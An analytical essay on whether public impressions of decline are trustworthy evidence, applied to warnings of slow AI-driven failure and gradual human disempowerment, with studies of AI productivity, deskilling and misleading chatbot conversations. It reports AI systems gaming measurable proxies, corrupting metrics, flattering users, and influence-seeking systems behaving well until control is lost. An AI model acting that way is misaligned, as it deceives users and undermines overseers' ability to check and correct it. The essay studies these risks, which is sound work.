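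The results are weaker outside the study of opinions. In a master's thesis, *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, Diep (2025) asked 644 Americans how 13 aspects of society had changed during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most people got the direction right for five, including depression, charitable giving and religiosity. On the other eight they did no better than chance or were wrong, and overall they were too pessimistic. A person who assumed that everything was getting worse would also have been right about some of these changes.

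*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compared what Indonesian villagers thought about corruption in a local road project with an estimate of how much money had gone missing. The villagers could distinguish corruption in the project from corruption in the village generally, but their opinions were only weakly related to the amount missing. One reason was that officials hid their theft where villagers were least likely to detect it. The study compared projects rather than changes over time, but it suggests a general problem, because people who cause a decline may have reasons to hide it.

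People may also report that something has changed when they have only noticed how common it is. Lopez and Graham found that Americans in counties with more property crime were more likely to say that crime had risen nationally over the past year. But a high crime rate in a county doesn't show that crime has risen there, let alone nationally.

For everyday morality, nobody can yet say whether the public's judgement is biased but still tracks change, or doesn't track change at all. Researchers can check whether beliefs followed changes in opinions, prices and crime, because all three have risen and fallen by measurable amounts. The best measures of kindness, however, are nearly flat and mostly start around 2000. If kindness hasn't changed, both kinds of judgement would produce the same answers. The exceptions people make for the treatment of minorities suggest that their judgement isn't completely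 unresponsive to change, but these are large changes that everyone has heard about.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

A claim of decline can be true even if biased memory and bad news led people to believe it. Dismissing the claim for that reason would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. A hypochondriac, for example, would probably believe he was seriously ill even if he were well, but he can still fall ill.

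If, as such an explanation implies, people would report decline whether or not there was one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their complaint is worthless as evidence. In the earlier example, the chance of a real decline would go back from 33% to 30%, where it was before the poll. To get below 30%, we would need evidence about the decline itself.

Mastroianni and Gilbert avoid this mistake. They base their case that the decline is imaginary on the flat ratings and use BEAM only to explain why people believe in it anyway, so their case doesn't depend on BEAM being right. The argument that people have complained about the young for 2,500 years is easier to misuse, because it gives a good reason to ignore the complaint but not a fall in reading scores.

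The same rule applies to optimists. A politician in office has an obvious motive to say that crime is down, but the claim may still be true.

### Better evidence

For most everyday behaviour, the best evidence comes from asking people the same question about a specific act year after year, such as whether anyone has mugged them in the past twelve months. This largely avoids the problems of distant memories and changing standards. The main weakness is that the surveys must have started before the change did. A change in method can also be mistaken for a real change. In May 2019, for example, the German part of the European inflation survey changed how it collected answers, which Meyler and Reiche say caused a break in the data.

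Records kept at the time come next. They can reach back much further than surveys, and for murder or child deaths they are better than any survey. But they cover only what somebody chose to record. According to Lopez and Graham, people typically report fewer than 70% of cases to the police for most kinds of violent crime, and this share changes from year to year. They add that people who become more worried about crime may report more of it, so worry alone could make the records look worse.

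Direct experience is less reliable than either, but more reliable than a general impression of the country. On average, the share of Americans who say crime is rising where they live is about 20 points lower than the share who say it is rising nationally. But one person sees very little. Suppose a shop assistant serves 100 strangers a year and 10% of strangers are rude. By chance alone, the number of rude customers would usually vary from 4 to 16. If rudeness rose to 12%, the assistant would have almost no chance of noticing from one year to the next. Direct experience is most reliable when the change is large, when it affects something people meet all the time, and when they write down what happened instead of relying on memory.

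A successful prediction can be strong evidence of decline if it would probably have failed unless the decline were real. For example, someone who believes that honesty is falling could predict that people will return fewer lost wallets in 2036 than in 2026, and say how many fewer. Committing to the prediction in advance prevents them from later choosing whichever figures support their belief. But this test takes ten years, and a single success may be luck, as the record of forecasts about civilizations shows. The test also depends on the other sources, because someone has to count the returned wallets in both years.

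## What this means for warnings of slow, unnoticed decline caused by AI

Most people who complain of decline say that things have already got worse, whereas researchers who warn of a slow AI failure mainly predict that things will get worse. Some of these researchers add that people may not recognise the failure while it is happening. If that is right, the amount of public complaint is a poor test of the prediction.

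### What people would fail to notice

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential version of the warning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but it can't easily tell how many crimes it has prevented. Machine learning works by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it helps most with goals that can be scored.

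Christiano expects companies and governments to give such systems measurable proxies for what they want. He thinks people will correct the proxies for a while, but eventually cheating will be the best way to raise a score. Police could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors could end up with advisers who only persuade them that their money is having an effect.

He expects many people to have a "vague sense that something has gone wrong", and he expects that some states will try to slow down but fall behind their rivals. But there might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. They wouldn't notice that their measures of success no longer matched what they wanted, or that they were losing the power to fix this.

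The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. AI systems that seek influence behave well until society could no longer recover if they began to behave badly, so people would notice the failure, but too late to reverse it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. AI would gradually replace people in the economy, culture and other systems, and people would then lose their means of keeping those systems in line with human values (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026). A government that no longer needs its citizens' work, for example, has less reason to look after them.

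In this scenario, people could easily mistake formal control for real control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge after losing any effective influence. For instance, ministers might still sign every law long after AI advisers had begun to decide what the laws contained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that each loss of control could be too subtle to notice until people had given up their authority.

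### Whether the warnings are more of the same

One response is that these warnings are just the latest complaint about decline. The argument goes like this:

1. People in many periods have believed that their society was getting worse.
2. They were often wrong, because of how they remembered the past and what they heard about the present.
3. Warnings of a slow AI failure are beliefs of the same kind.
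4. So these warnings are probably wrong too.

The weak point is the claim that belief in moral decline and warnings about AI are the same kind of belief. Someone who says that people have become less honest is comparing the present with a remembered past. Christiano and Kulveit's arguments are about incentives and don't depend on the past having been better. Their claims about incentives may be false, but not because they remember the past too fondly.

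Tom Davidson directly criticises the argument about incentives in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if people no longer earn wages, some will still own capital and receive the income from it. He expects this to concentrate power in a few hands rather than disempower everyone. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of governments and AI companies would also lose control if researchers can make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

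Theorists who argue from incentives may still be drawn to stories of decline. Paul Ehrlich also had a mechanism, that population growth would outrun the food supply, but the famines he predicted did not come. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, contain plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. A writer drawn to decline might well leave out opposition such as strikes, lawsuits and elections.

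This is a good reason to look for forces the theorists have left out, but dismissing their conclusion because they are pessimists would commit the genetic fallacy. The argument from past complaints works best against people whose only evidence is that things seem to be getting worse.

### Whether people would notice in time

The same research on pessimism can also be used to argue that a slow AI failure would not go unnoticed:

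1. People readily report decline, even when there is none.
2. So they would also report a real decline caused by AI.
3. Once they reported it, society would respond in time.

People fail to notice some real losses, as the research on fish and birds shows. Even if they did report a decline caused by AI, their complaint would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they would be about as likely to make it if there were no decline. A government that had heard the same complaint every year for decades would have little reason to treat the latest one as urgent. Christiano's scenario allows for this, since the public's vague unease leads to demands for reform, but he expects most of them to be badly directed.

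Someone who tells a pollster that AI is making society worse is making two judgements, that society is getting worse and that AI is the reason. A person who always thinks society is getting worse only has to accept AI as the latest cause, and people tend to blame technologies they did not grow up with. If fewer people blamed AI in ten years, the reason could be that AI had become less harmful or that people had got used to it. Pollsters would learn more by asking every year about specific experiences, such as whether respondents had tried to get a human to review an automated decision and whether they had succeeded.

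Davidson gives a better reason for optimism, one that doesn't depend on people being generally too gloomy. He argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are doing well. He also argues that because the harm is gradual, people will understand it much better once it begins and can use AI to help them respond.

This argument is most convincing when AI harms some people and not others, because the difference is easy to see. It is less convincing for shared goods. If all the citizens of a country lose influence over their government together, they can't compare themselves with fellow citizens who kept it. Davidson also describes how his optimism could prove wrong. In the strongest version of the theory he can construct, people prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that those systems mislead them.

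Jedlička thinks it implausible that societies would fail to reflect on what was happening to them, and he expects serious conflict over AI. But he stresses that people react to their interpretation of events, which may be wrong. His example is a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Strong opposition to AI is therefore quite likely, but it might be aimed at the wrong thing.

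### Evidence that people misjudge AI's effects on them

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether people notice how AI affects them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 software developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

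AI had slowed the developers down, but they believed it had sped them up, which is the opposite of an illusory decline. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never learns how long the task would have taken without it.

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the developers' belief may now be true. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. The true benefit is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they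 didn't want to do them without it.

This also shows why the effects of a popular technology are hard to measure. The more people depend on it, the harder it is to find anyone willing to go without it for comparison.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, learning about a measured error can make people more cautious, although METR notes that its staff may have overcorrected or may do different work.

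Doctors who use AI could lose skills without noticing. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence of this. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI tool that helps to spot growths. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

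If the doctors really had become less skilled, they could hardly have noticed it from their own experience. Each did about 34 unassisted examinations in the later period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of them at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. Chance alone often changes such a count by two or three, and doctors don't see the growths they miss. The drop became visible only when researchers combined 1,443 examinations.

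Sharma and colleagues studied a more personal kind of harm. They used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025. Each conversation was rated for the risk that it would lead the user to believe something false, leave moral judgements to Claude or act against their own values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false belief. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

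In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the conversations with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average. The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's output with bad results. Some had sent messages that Claude had written for them and later told Claude "it wasn't me". But approval did not fall in this way among users who had adopted false beliefs, and Sharma and colleagues found that most of them kept those beliefs.

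This contrast may come partly from the method. The researchers identified harmful actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings from those users are not surprising. But they could identify a false belief from what a user said or did, without any sign of regret. The study also can't show what share of harmed users eventually notice, because someone who regrets a message a month later may never tell Claude. It does show that people can be pleased with a conversation that misleads them.

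### Whether only measurement can settle the question

If people's impressions are this unreliable, it is tempting to ignore them altogether:

1. People report decline when there is none and miss it when it is real.
2. So their impressions can't show whether AI is making society worse.
3. Measurements can show this.
4. So only measurements can settle the question.

Christiano's theory directly challenges the claim that measurements can show a decline, because he expects AI systems to corrupt the measures. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Burglaries then rise to 1,200, but an AI system the police have set to reduce recorded crime makes reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims do it. The police now record 480 burglaries, 20% fewer than before, even though the actual number has risen by 20%.

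A survey asking residents whether anyone had burgled their home would reveal the problem. Measures are more trustworthy when the people who collect them have nothing to gain from a good result. Small samples can also be enough. If auditors checked 200 randomly chosen automated decisions by hand, they could estimate the share of wrong ones to within about 7 percentage points, even if the system had made millions of decisions.

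But this works only while people can still tell a wrong decision from a right one. Christiano expects the systems to eventually become too complex for people to check without AI. The checking AI would then have a proxy of its own. His objection is therefore much stronger for a distant future than for today, when auditors can still check most decisions.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users or agreed with them too readily half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. The company measured a problem and reduced it, much as Davidson would hope. But Anthropic also chose the measure. If the measure doesn't detect subtle flattery, training could replace obvious flattery with subtle flattery. Nothing in the result suggests that this happened, but the same measure could not rule it out.

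People's own reports are still useful. The users who regretted sending messages that Claude wrote provided evidence that a count of messages could not have. Measuring losses also doesn't show which ones matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but not necessarily any power over their lives. Davidson argues that people could even gain control over what happens by handing decisions to an AI system that shares their aims. Whether a society has lost influence depends partly on what kinds of influence its members care about.

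### What would count for or against a slow failure

Rising incomes and widespread gloom would be little help in judging whether Christiano's scenario is happening, because both occur in that scenario and in ordinary life in a rich country. Better evidence would come from situations where a slow failure and harmless progress should lead to different results.

| What to check | Evidence for a slow failure | Evidence against |
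|---|---|---|
| Scores that AI systems work to improve | Scores rise while independent checks get worse | Both improve together |
| People's work without AI | They lose the skills they need to check AI's work | They keep those skills |
| Attempts to overrule AI systems | These fail more and more often | These keep working, even when they are costly |
| Harms that developers say they have fixed | These return in a form that is harder to detect | Independent tests find that they have gone |

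None of these would be conclusive alone. The Polish study matches the second row's evidence for a slow failure, but it covers only one skill in four clinics.

Proponents of these warnings have suggested things to watch more often than results that would prove them wrong. Christiano's essay gives no dates or thresholds, although his examples, such as reported crime versus actual crime, could easily become tests. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*, Kulveit and colleagues made finding the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised a research priority. Until someone finds these points, nobody can say how close society is to them.

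*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is more specific. It lists observable signs that institutions are losing their abilities, and its model assumes a loss of 8% a year, which would halve an institution's capacity in just over eight years. But the 8% is based on earlier research, such as studies of companies that outsource work, rather than on institutions that have adopted advanced AI. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, so halving could take anywhere from about 4 to 23 years. Even so, if institutions that relied heavily on AI had lost almost nothing after ten years, that would count against the model.

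The Claude study, co-written by Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, could provide another test. In the conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The random sample from December 2025 is a better baseline. Proponents could predict now what the same test will find in 2030, and say what result would change their minds.

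Even a large rise would show only that more individuals were relying on AI in harmful ways, not that governments and markets had stopped serving people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. That is very hard to prove in advance but easier to disprove. If a government took back a job it had given to AI and did it well, that particular loss of control would have been reversible.
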